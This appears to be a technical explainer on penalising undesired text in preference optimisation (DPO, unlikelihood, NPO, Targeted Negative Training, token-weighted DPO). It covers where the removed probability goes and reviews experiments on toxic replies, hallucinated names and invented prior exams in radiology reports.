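# Preference-optimisation penalties on undesired text, and how far they transfer

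## How a training loss lowers the probability of a chosen piece of text

Preference optimisation methods train a language model on comparisons. Each training example has a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has judged better, and training shifts the model towards the better one. The best-known method, Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO), dates from 2023. Developers often also want the model to stop producing particular words, lines or whole answers, such as slurs, invented medical findings, stock phrases or instructions for building a weapon. One way to try this is to flag that text in the training data and add a penalty that lowers its probability.

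The penalty applies to text that somebody flagged, but the people who use it usually want to suppress much more. If the flagged text is an insult, for example, they also want to suppress its other wordings and keep other prompts from producing it. Experiments are needed to determine whether the penalty does this and what else the model loses as a result, but part of the answer follows from the loss functions.

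DPO has become somewhat less well regarded since 2024. In *Lecture 6* of his course on training models from human feedback, Lambert describes it as a way to get a solid model, but not the best one. He also lists open models from late 2025 whose developers still used DPO or a closely related method, including Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2.

### Tokens, products and the softmax

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given everything that came before. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these:

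$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $\theta$ its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), $y_t$ the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it and $T$ the length of the response. The product shrinks quickly as the response gets longer, and a hundred tokens at probability 0.5 each give about $8\times10^{-31}$. Researchers therefore use logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Lowering a log-probability by 1 divides the probability by about 2.7.

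The token probabilities come out of a function called the softmax. The network produces a score $a_i$ for each token $i$, and

$$p_i=\frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

All the scores appear in the denominator, and the probabilities always sum to one. Lowering one token's probability therefore raises the total probability of the others. The same holds for whole continuations, because the probabilities of all possible continuations of a prompt also sum to one.

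Even in the simplest case, gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts the weights, changes the other tokens' scores as well as the flagged token's. The derivative of $\log p_i$ with respect to another token's score $a_j$ is $-p_j$, so a step that lowers $\log p_i$ raises every other score in proportion to the probability that token already has. The most likely alternatives therefore gain most, which researchers call the squeezing effect. If only the flagged token's score fell, the remaining tokens would keep their ratios to one another. In a real network the scores also share weights, which can move them in further ways that no formula for a single position captures.

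### The DPO loss constrains a gap

Before DPO, developers trained a separate reward model on human comparisons and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model score well on it. The objective was the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the model's KL divergence from a reference model. The reference model is a frozen copy from before this stage, and KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the known solution to that problem. For a reward $r$, the best model is

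$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive. Solving the equation for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly. Let $\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$ stand for the reward that the model in training implies, without the part that cancels. The loss is then

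$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the dispreferred one, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training pairs. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The constant $\beta$, often about 0.1, sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference. The gradient is

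$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta$ is the vector of derivatives with respect to the weights. Training moves against this gradient, which pushes the preferred response up and the dispreferred one down. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is large when the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as the gap opens. It does real work: Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

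DPO takes little compute because $Z(x)$ cancels, but the cancellation also leaves the absolute log-probabilities of both responses unconstrained. Suppose the reference model gives each response a log-probability of −20. One trained model moves the preferred response to −18 and the dispreferred one to −22, while another moves them to −30 and −34. The gap is 4 in both cases, so with $\beta=0.1$ both models have a loss of 0.513. Yet the preferred response has become about seven times more likely under the first model and about 22,000 times less likely under the second.

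Lowering the probability of the dispreferred response can widen the gap much further than raising that of the preferred one. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) plots the loss for a case where the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the dispreferred one 0.1. Raising the preferred response to 1 would widen the gap by only 0.9 log units. Cutting the dispreferred one to 0.001 widens it by 4.6, and further cuts widen it without limit. The loss can therefore approach its minimum through suppression alone, whatever happens to the preferred response.

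Measurements on small models support this. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, on a public dataset of human preference comparisons. The log-probability of the dispreferred responses fell by 26.35, and that of the preferred responses fell by 11.90. DPO's objective still improved, because the gap between the two widened by 14.45. The log-probability of the output that the model already rated most likely rose by 5.85. The drop in the probability of preferred responses is called likelihood displacement, and it tends to persist. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in the next three.

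The loss has no term for responses outside the pair. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that if good answers are absent from the comparisons, the objective contains no explicit gradient to raise their probability, however low the loss gets. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that probability may also shift to other non-preferred outputs, especially those that were likely to begin with.

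### Three penalties

The oldest and bluntest penalty is negative likelihood. Ordinary training lowers $-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ on text the model should imitate; negative likelihood flips the sign on text it should avoid:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NL}}=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Researchers who work on unlearning, the removal of particular training data from a trained model, call the same procedure gradient ascent. Its weakness is that the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound, so the formula has no point at which the penalty is complete. A flagged token with a probability of one in a million is pushed down about as hard as one with a probability of one in ten.

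Unlikelihood replaces this with a quantity that does have a floor. For a flagged token with probability $p$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}=-\log(1-p)$$

which is zero when $p$ is zero. The idea comes from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, who wanted to cure language models of repeating themselves. At each position they flagged the tokens that had already appeared in the context, except the correct next one, summed the penalty over them, and added it with a weight $\alpha$ to the usual likelihood loss. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, the share of repeated four-word sequences in its continuations fell from 0.442 to 0.283. They then ran 1,500 further updates in which the model wrote its own continuations and the loss penalised the repeats in them. That brought the figure to 0.058, against 0.006 in human writing. Perplexity,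 a standard measure of prediction error, rose from 25.64 to 26.72, a small price.

In that early success, each penalty was paired with a likelihood term for the true next token at the same position, so training could shift the freed probability to that token. Many later uses lack this advantage. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi (2024), in *Towards Minimal Targeted Updates of Language Models with Targeted Negative Training*, point out that there is no such term when the data are a model's own outputs with the bad words marked. Someone would have to write a correction for each one.

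Negative Preference Optimisation (NPO) comes from the unlearning literature. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, took the DPO loss and dropped the preferred response, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

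averaged over the flagged examples. This too has a floor of zero. As $\beta$ approaches zero its gradient becomes that of negative likelihood, and at larger $\beta$ the push weakens once the text has become much rarer than it was under the reference model. In a simple classifier, Zhang, Lin and colleagues proved that the weights drift away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under negative likelihood, but only with its logarithm under NPO.

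All three gradients point in the direction of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and differ only in a multiplier. The table gives this multiplier for a single flagged token whose probability falls from 0.40, the reference model's value, to 0.004.

| Penalty | Multiplier | At 0.40 | At 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood | $p/(1-p)$ | 0.67 | 0.004 |
| NPO, $\beta=1$ | $2p^\beta/(p^\beta+p_{\text{ref}}^\beta)$ | 1 | 0.02 |
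| NPO, $\beta=0.1$ | the same | 1 | 0.77 |

With the small $\beta$ common in practice, NPO hardly reduces the gradient as a single word's probability falls. The gradient shrinks noticeably only on long answers, where the log-probability can fall by tens of units.

### Adding a term, or reweighting tokens

A developer who wants both the preference training and the penalty can add them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}$$

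where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pen}}$ is any of the penalties above and $\lambda$ sets its strength. Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, uses this form, with an extra factor that switches the penalty off for pairs the model already ranks correctly. The flagged text in such a sum can come from anywhere. It need not belong to the stored pair, and it needs no preferred partner.

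The other approach leaves the DPO loss in one piece and changes how much each token counts inside it. The log-probability of the dispreferred response is a sum over tokens, so one can give each token a weight $w_t$:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\;\longrightarrow\;\sum_t w_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,\,y_{l,<t})$$

with the same weights in the reference model's sum, and $w_t$ above 1 on the flagged span. Only tokens in the stored pair can receive a weight, so this route cannot touch text from elsewhere.

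Adding a penalty term and reweighting the DPO loss also behave differently late in training. If the added term is negative likelihood on the dispreferred response, the downward push on that response has strength $\beta\sigma(\cdot)+\lambda$. The first part shrinks as the gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses widens, but $\lambda$ stays constant. Cho and colleagues make the same calculation for an added term that raises the preferred response. At the common settings of $\beta=0.1$ and a weight of 1, that term outweighs DPO's own push on the preferred response at least tenfold from the first step. Under reweighting, the push on a flagged token has strength $\beta\sigma(\cdot)\,w_t$, so all of it fades as the gap widens. Using unlikelihood or NPO as the added term narrows the difference, because their multipliers also fade, but at a rate that depends on the flagged text's own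 probability rather than on the gap.

Some weights in the loss apply to a whole response rather than to individual tokens. Mouiche and Bahi multiply the dispreferred term by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks once the response has become very unlikely. One version computes this factor from the response's least likely tokens, but still applies a single value to the whole response. The factor reduces the pressure to lower the response's probability, whereas weights on a flagged span increase that pressure.

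Neither construction specifies where the probability it removes should go. The preferred response supplies a replacement only at the first token where the two responses differ. After that token, the contexts are no longer the same, and raising a token's probability in one context doesn't specify what should follow in the other.

### Where the freed probability goes

Suppose a prompt has only four possible continuations: a flagged insult with probability 0.40, an unflagged variant of it with probability 0.25, a neutral reply with probability 0.20, and a refusal with probability 0.15. The first two are unsafe, so the total probability of unsafe text is 0.65. Training then lowers the flagged insult's probability to zero.

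| | Insult | Variant | Neutral | Refusal | Unsafe total | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Shared in proportion | 0 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| All to the variant | 0 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| All to the refusal | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Sharing in proportion means dividing the three remaining probabilities by 0.60 so that they sum to one again. Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi set this outcome as the target for a minimal update because it is the closest to the original of all distributions that never produce the flagged text, which matches the last column. It is an improvement, but the variant is now more likely than before. If the variant receives all the removed probability, the model insults people exactly as often as it did, in different words. The safest outcome is the furthest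 from the original model, so a developer cannot in general get both the smallest change and the largest drop in unsafe text.

In the last three rows, unlikelihood and NPO are both exactly zero and negative likelihood diverges to minus infinity, so a developer watching the penalty during training could not tell the rows apart.

A simple case can produce the third row. Suppose the insult is "You utter fool" and the variant is "You utter idiot", each word is a single token, and no other reply begins the same way. The shared opening has probability 0.65, and after it the model picks "fool" with probability 0.62 and "idiot" with 0.38. If the penalty flags only the word "fool", sets its probability to zero at that position and shares that probability in proportion among the other tokens there, "idiot" becomes certain after the shared opening. The variant then rises to 0.65, while the neutral reply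 and the refusal don't change. Flagging the phrase from its first word would instead raise the neutral reply to 0.57 and the refusal to 0.43, but it would also suppress any harmless replies that began with "You", if the model had any.

### Kinds of transfer

What saves penalties from being useless outside the flagged text is that all contexts share the same weights. A small training step of size $\eta$ against flagged text $y$ changes the log-probability of some other text $y'$, under a prompt $x'$, by roughly

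$$-\,\eta\,m\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $m$ is the penalty's multiplier, times $\lambda$ if the penalty is an added term. If raising $y$ and raising $y'$ would call for similar changes to the weights, the product of the two gradients is positive and $y'$ falls along with $y$. If the two compete for the same probability, the product can be negative and $y'$ rises. For the insult and its variant both forces operate at once, and no inspection of the loss reveals which is stronger.

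Experiments look for a fall in undesired text in several places, and success in one of them implies little about the next:

- The same span under new prompts. The flagged words stay fixed and only the context changes. A penalty that fails here has done little more than memorise its training examples.
- Unflagged rephrasings. This is the variant in the table above: a synonym, a reordered sentence, the same false claim in a longer form.
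- Related topics. Training against answers about one kind of weapon may or may not lower the rate of answers about another. Too much reach in this direction appears as a cost, when the model starts to refuse harmless questions that merely resemble the flagged ones.
- Other languages. Here the flagged tokens may not occur at all, so any fall must come from something the languages share inside the network.
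- Prompts written to elicit the behaviour. An attacker searches for contexts in which the undesired text is still likely, and an average over ordinary prompts can look excellent while a few such contexts remain.

The probability of the flagged text itself has no bearing on any of these. The redistribution table shows why for short spans. Whole completions are also very unlikely to reappear word for word even before the penalty is applied. At 0.5 per token, a stored answer of 100 tokens starts with a probability of $8\times10^{-31}$, and lowering that to $10^{-40}$ makes no difference that a user could observe. Any visible improvement or damage must therefore come from changes in the probabilities of other answers. Detecting it requires sampling from the trained model with prompts and wordings that were not in the training data, judging the outputs, and comparing the rate of undesired text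 with that of the reference model.

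## Targeted Negative Training on flagged words in summaries and comments

Zhang, Ranganath and Tafvizi made this kind of comparison in 2024, using small language models that summarised news articles or replied to online comments. They flagged invented names in the summaries and toxic phrases in the replies, trained the models to avoid them, and counted both again on inputs not used in training. Their method, Targeted Negative Training (TNT), sets a target probability for every token in the vocabulary at each position, whereas the older penalties only lower the flagged token's probability.

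### What the older penalties leave open

Negative likelihood and unlikelihood don't specify which tokens should gain the probability taken from a flagged word, so in practice developers add an ordinary likelihood term for the unflagged tokens of the same output. Zhang and colleagues found that without this term, the model produced only garbled text after a few training steps. But the term doesn't apply at the flagged word itself, and the negative likelihood loss, which can decrease without limit, may come to outweigh it.

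In the earlier paper *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, He and Glass (2019) trained a dialogue model against malicious replies and found that this lowered the probability of almost every word in the penalised sentences, including harmless ones. In "i shall take my revenge", they would have wanted only "take my revenge" to become less likely.

### The closest distribution without the flagged tokens

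Zhang and colleagues ask for the smallest change that removes the flagged tokens. Let $p$ be the original model's distribution at one position, $N$ the set of flagged tokens there, and $m$ their total probability. Among all distributions $q$ that give every token in $N$ zero probability, they choose the one that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

This is the reverse KL divergence, with the new distribution as the first argument. The forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is infinite whenever $q$ gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability under $p$, so it can't rank the candidates.

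The paper takes the solution from a general theorem, but a short calculation also gives it. Define $p^*(x)=p(x)/(1-m)$ for unflagged tokens and $p^*(x)=0$ for flagged ones. For every $q$ that meets the condition, $p(x)=(1-m)\,p^*(x)$ wherever $q(x)$ is above zero, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)-\log(1-m)$$

The last term is the same for every candidate $q$. The first term is never negative and is zero only when $q=p^*$, so $p^*$ is the unique solution. It gives flagged tokens zero probability and divides the other tokens' probabilities by their sum. Sampling from the original model and discarding every flagged draw gives the same distribution.

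*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) defines the same target over whole outputs, so renormalising also lowers the probability of openings that tend to lead to a flagged word. TNT renormalises only at the flagged word and leaves the probabilities of earlier words unchanged. In the earlier example of the two insults, the whole-output target shares the freed probability among all the remaining replies. The token-level target gives all of it to the other insult, which is a larger change, so a minimal change at each position is not always a minimal change to what the model writes.

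The documentation for Google's *T5Patches*, the code released with the method, also warns that the position of the flag affects which outputs become rarer. Zhang and colleagues recommend flagging where the text stops being acceptable. In their experiments, they flagged undesired phrases from the first token, which works as long as good replacements don't begin the same way.

### How the training works

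The procedure has five steps:

1. The trained model writes an output for each training input, and a detector flags the undesired tokens in it.
2. A frozen copy of the model serves as the reference throughout.
3. For each batch, both models read the outputs. A single output is only one sample from an enormous set of possible texts, but reading it yields the complete token distribution at every position.
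4. At unflagged positions the target is the frozen model's distribution. At flagged positions it is that distribution renormalised without the flagged token.
5. A gradient step moves the current model towards these targets.

With $F$ for the set of flagged positions, the loss for one output is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TNT}}=\alpha\sum_{t\in F}D_n\big(p^*_t,\pi_{\theta,t}\big)+\sum_{t\notin F}D_p\big(p_t,\pi_{\theta,t}\big)$$

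where $D_n$ and $D_p$ are divergences that the developer chooses and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Positions after a flagged token stay in the sum even though the ideal model would never reach them, because including them helped to hold the model near its original behaviour.

The forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|\pi_\theta)$, has a close relation to unlikelihood. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the current model still gives the flagged token, and $r$ its distribution over the other tokens, rescaled to sum to one. Then

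$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=-\log(1-\varepsilon)+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,r)$$

The first term is exactly the unlikelihood penalty. The second, which unlikelihood lacks, penalises moving the freed probability to the wrong tokens.

The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|p^*)$, would be infinite for any model that gives the flagged token some probability, as a softmax always does. Zhang and colleagues therefore add 0.000001 to every entry of the target and rescale it. The reverse version still penalises probability left on the flagged token much more heavily. If the model keeps 1% there and otherwise matches the target, the forward divergence is about 0.01 and the reverse about 0.08.

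The five variants differ in the loss they use at flagged positions and elsewhere. TNFF uses the forward divergence everywhere, and TNRR uses the reverse. TNRF uses the reverse divergence at flagged positions and the forward elsewhere. At flagged positions, TNFLL uses the forward divergence and TNRLL uses the reverse; both use ordinary likelihood elsewhere.

Researchers have since disagreed about whether the reference should stay frozen. *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (2025) reports that when the target moves with the model, the output tends to collapse to the most frequent token. *Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the target from the current model at each step, reducing the flagged token's probability to its value under a uniform distribution. It reports a better balance of forgetting and retained knowledge than NPO on a news benchmark, and better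 results with the reverse divergence than with the forward one. For a minimal update the frozen reference makes more sense, because a target rebuilt from the current model inherits any drift among the unflagged tokens and can't correct it.

### Two tasks and two automatic detectors

The main experiments used T5-base, a Google model with 220 million parameters. For the first task, Zhang and colleagues trained it on XSUM, a dataset of about 226,000 news articles with short summaries, to summarise articles. One program then picked out the names in each generated summary, and another checked whether those names appeared in the article. By this test, 21.3% of the summaries contained a hallucinated name.

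For the second task, the model learned to reply to comments from Civil Comments, a collection of posts from online forums. The researchers removed some of the clean examples, which raised the share of training replies containing a word from a list of obscenities from 2% to about 10%. They also trained a classifier on comments in which people had marked the toxic spans. The classifier flagged text as toxic in 8.2% of the model's replies.

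In both tasks, the same detector flagged the words and scored the results. The comparison methods were negative likelihood and unlikelihood, each combined with ordinary likelihood training on the unflagged tokens. Every method ran at penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 10,000. All outputs came from greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

### What each method cost

The table compares models that cut the undesired text by at least 75%. BLEU measures how closely a model's short word sequences match those in the original model's outputs, and 100 means identical text. The last two columns count obvious faults: a single word repeated several times in a row, and stray question marks in the middle of a sentence.

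| Task and method | BLEU | Identical outputs | Undesired text | Word repeats | Stray "??" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Summaries:** original | 100 | 100% | 21.3% | 76 | 0 |
| Negative likelihood | 32.8 | 1.5% | 3.1% | 1,297 | 92 |
| Unlikelihood | 50.3 | 8.2% | 3.4% | 127 | 324 |
| TNRLL | 49.2 | 7.3% | 3.7% | 99 | 67 |
| **Replies:** original | 100 | 100% | 8.2% | 16 | 4 |
| Negative likelihood | 13.6 | 2.1% | 1.8% | 287 | 136 |
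| Unlikelihood | 37.1 | 20.4% | 1.7% | 23 | 1,122 |
| TNFLL | 33.8 | 18.2% | 1.8% | 36 | 1 |
| TNRLL | 39.2 | 22.9% | 1.9% | 23 | 1 |
| TNRR | 56.0 | 35.1% | 1.4% | 34 | 3 |
| TNRF | 60.2 | 39.6% | 1.0% | 21 | 3 |
| TNFF | 61.1 | 40.1% | 1.9% | 33 | 3 |

The older penalties damage the text in different ways. Negative likelihood produces repetition, at about 17 times the original model's rate in summaries and 18 times in replies. The paper's text gives a 38-fold rise for one dataset, which doesn't match its own counts. Unlikelihood produces stray question marks. Where the original model wrote "I'm sorry, but I'm not a troll", the unlikelihood model wrote "not a ?? inbot" and the TNFLL model wrote "not a joker".

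TNFLL and TNRLL share their likelihood term with the older methods and differ only at flagged positions, so the table shows what each half of the loss contributes. Specifying where the freed probability goes cuts the stray question marks in replies from 1,122 to 1 but hardly changes the similarity to the original. That similarity improves when the loss also compares full distributions at the unflagged positions, which raises BLEU from 39 to about 60.

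The evidence for TNT is weaker on summaries. Only one variant appears in the comparison, and its BLEU is slightly below unlikelihood's, so its advantage there is that it produces fewer faults (166 against 451). Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the variants which change the model least have difficulty achieving the largest reductions. TNFF in particular stops improving at a certain level however strong the penalty, perhaps partly because the forward divergence only lightly penalises what remains of the undesired text. TNT does better at smaller reductions. The older methods never exceed a BLEU of 54 on summaries or 40 on replies at any penalty strength, while the variants that compare full distributions can reach much higher similarity by giving up some of the reduction.

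The simpler remedy of removing the bad examples and training on the rest did worse on summaries than Targeted Negative Training. Fine-tuning the existing model on the filtered data reduced hallucinations only to 13.6%, with a BLEU of 48.0. Retraining from T5's original weights reduced them to 9.4%, but with a BLEU of 35.9.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the summary experiment on a 1-billion-parameter version of PaLM 2, a later Google model. For reductions of up to about 50%, TNT kept the outputs closer to the original than the older penalties did. Beyond that, the older penalties had the better trade-off on similarity, though they introduced obvious faults much more often. The researchers suggest that the larger model is harder to update, and they did not test any models bigger than this one.

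### How minimal the update was

The derivation gives a way to check the trained models against their target. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token, and renormalising never changes which unflagged token is most likely. A model that reached the target exactly would therefore repeat, word for word, every output in which the detector had found nothing, which is about 92% of the replies and 79% of the summaries. The best TNT model left 40% of the replies unchanged, and the one in the summary comparison left 7% of the summaries unchanged. Even if the target is minimal, the trained models were far from it, presumably because changes to shared weights spread to other contexts.

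Some changes made the text worse in ways the detector could not catch. One article reported that the airline Aer Lingus was ending a summer service early because of poor seat sales. The original summary gave the reason as a lack of passengers and named two places that the article didn't. TNFLL removed the place names but changed the reason to "a lack of capacity", which contradicts the article. The detector only checks names, so this summary counts as a success.

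### New prompts, and words nobody flagged

All the rates in the table come from held-out inputs, so the penalties did transfer to new prompts, though these came from the same two datasets. The results also depended on the source of the flagged text. When the researchers trained the reply model on toxic spans from people's comments instead of from its own outputs, the area under the curve of similarity against reduction fell from 73.9 to 41.9 for TNT and from 32.9 to 7.4 for the older penalties.

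Nobody measured unflagged synonyms separately. The toxicity classifier uses context and can recognise insults that were not flagged in training, so the fall in the toxicity rate from 8.2% to 1.0% suggests that the model did not simply switch to other insults the classifier can detect. But the classifier scored only 65.8 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines missed spans and false alarms. An insult it regularly misses would not be flagged in training or counted in the toxicity rate at test, even if it became much more common.

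The TNT paper acknowledges that the method could make similar bad words more frequent if they appeared in the outputs but nobody flagged them. The target divides every unflagged probability by $1-m$, so it raises an unflagged insult along with the harmless words. Under greedy decoding, a synonym in second place goes from never appearing in that context to always appearing. In *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for negative likelihood by assuming that only the flagged token's score moves. Under the squeezing effect, a likely synonym would gain even more. Their experiments offer only weak support for a shift to synonyms. When they applied their own loss to only the most likely token, general performance fell from about 0.63 to nearly zero. They attribute this to a shift to synonyms but did not count any, and such a shift would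 more naturally show up as failed forgetting than as lost general knowledge.

Blocking words during generation applies the same operation without training. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had language models play Taboo, in which players describe a word without using certain related ones. Setting the probability of the forbidden words and their inflected forms to zero raised a 4-billion-parameter model's share of valid descriptions from 34.0% to 98.5%. The model had to express the same ideas through synonyms or longer phrases, as the game requires, but a developer who wants to remove an idea is trying to prevent such substitutions.

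Zhang and colleagues respond by repeating the process, flagging new words as they appear. The target makes this easy, because removing two sets of tokens one after the other gives the same distribution in either order. Suppose five insults each have probability 0.10 at some position and harmless words share the other 0.50. After four rounds that flag one insult each, the probability of the last insult has risen to 0.17, but the total for insults has fallen from 0.50 to 0.17, and a fifth round removes it. Each round therefore makes insults less likely if the model samples at random. With greedy decoding, if no single harmless word started above 0.10, the model would keep producing insults at that position until all five had been flagged.

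Each further round also needs human readers or a different detector to find the new words, because the same classifier will miss what it missed the first time. The work grows with the number of alternatives, which is a serious burden for a developer with thousands of stock phrases to suppress. Other researchers later built Final Token Preference Optimization for that problem. The order of the flags makes no difference to the target, but it may well matter to a model that changes most of its outputs in a single round. Zhang and colleagues did not report a second round, so we don't know how much further the model would drift.

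## Weighting the offending lines in radiology reports, factual answers and reasoning

Targeted Negative Training needs a detector that marks individual words in the model's own output. Most preference data record only which of two whole responses is better, and DPO applies that judgement to every token. If a dispreferred answer has nine correct sentences and one false one, all ten enter the loss with the same weight. If the preferred answer also contains a false sentence, training pushes up that sentence's probability. Several groups have tried to correct this by weighting each token separately, and their methods differ mainly in where the weights come from.

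### How much correct text DPO penalises

The weights $w_t$ multiply each token's log-probability in the DPO loss and can apply to the preferred response as well as the dispreferred one. Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary DPO. A weight of 0 removes a token from the loss, but updates for other tokens can still change its probability.

How much correct text is at risk of being penalised depends on how the two responses differ. If they share an opening, its log-probability cancels exactly, so ordinary DPO doesn't penalise it. After the first difference the contexts diverge, so a sentence that appears in both responses no longer cancels exactly. But training raises its probability in one context and lowers it in a very similar one, so the two effects should largely offset each other. Answers written independently have little text in common, so the correct sentences in the dispreferred answer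 take the full penalty. Weighting the offending lines should therefore matter little for pairs that differ in one line and much more for independent answers.

### Invented earlier scans in radiology reports

Models that write radiology reports often compare an X-ray with an earlier one they never received. A report may state that the heart size is "unchanged", which also leaves the reader unsure whether the heart is enlarged. According to *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025), radiologists write such comparisons because they have the earlier scans, and a model trained on the reports without those scans copies the phrasing.

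In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tried to remove hallucinated references to prior exams from the output of a model that combined an image encoder with Llama 2 7B. They had trained the model on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays and reports. For the preference data, they chose 20,000 reports containing the letters "compar" and had GPT-4 label every line. Lines without a comparison stayed unchanged, and lines containing only a comparison were deleted. Where a line mixed a comparison with current information, GPT-4 rewrote it, so that "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". The original report was the dispreferred response and the edited report was the preferred one, which gave 19,806 usable pairs.

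In the loss, tokens in rewritten or deleted lines have a weight of 1 and all other tokens have a weight of $\gamma$:

$$w_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the line refers to an earlier exam}\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Setting $\gamma=1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting $\gamma=0$ ignores every line that the two reports share. The researchers tested each model on 1,383 new studies by counting lines that contained any of 43 word stems, such as "unchanged", "prior" and "interval". A radiologist or radiology resident also read the output for 33 studies without knowing which model had written it. RadGraph-F1 measures how well the output agrees with the clinical findings in the radiologist's report, after GPT-4 had edited comparisons out of that report. Higher scores are better.

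| Model | Lines citing an earlier exam, per report | Reports with any such line | RadGraph-F1 | Such lines per report, expert count | Reports with a major error, expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.34 | 51.6% | 0.192 | 0.97 | 64% |
| Fine-tuned on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 0.252 | 0.97 | 61% |
| DPO, $\gamma=1$ | 0.42 | 27.4% | 0.193 | 0.52 | 64% |
| DPO, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.28 | 20.9% | 0.176 | 0.30 | 85% |
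| DPO, $\gamma=0$ | 0.39 | 25.2% | 0.195 | 0.39 | 70% |

With all three DPO models, the automatic count of invented comparisons fell by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. The experts' count is better evidence of transfer, because the automatic count uses a list of word stems and could miss a comparison in unusual words. The experts' count fell by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2, so the penalty did reduce comparisons on new images, however they were worded, but the automatic count somewhat exaggerates the improvement. Both counts are per report, so a model could also lower them by writing shorter reports, which the training pairs encourage because the preferred reports lack the deleted lines.

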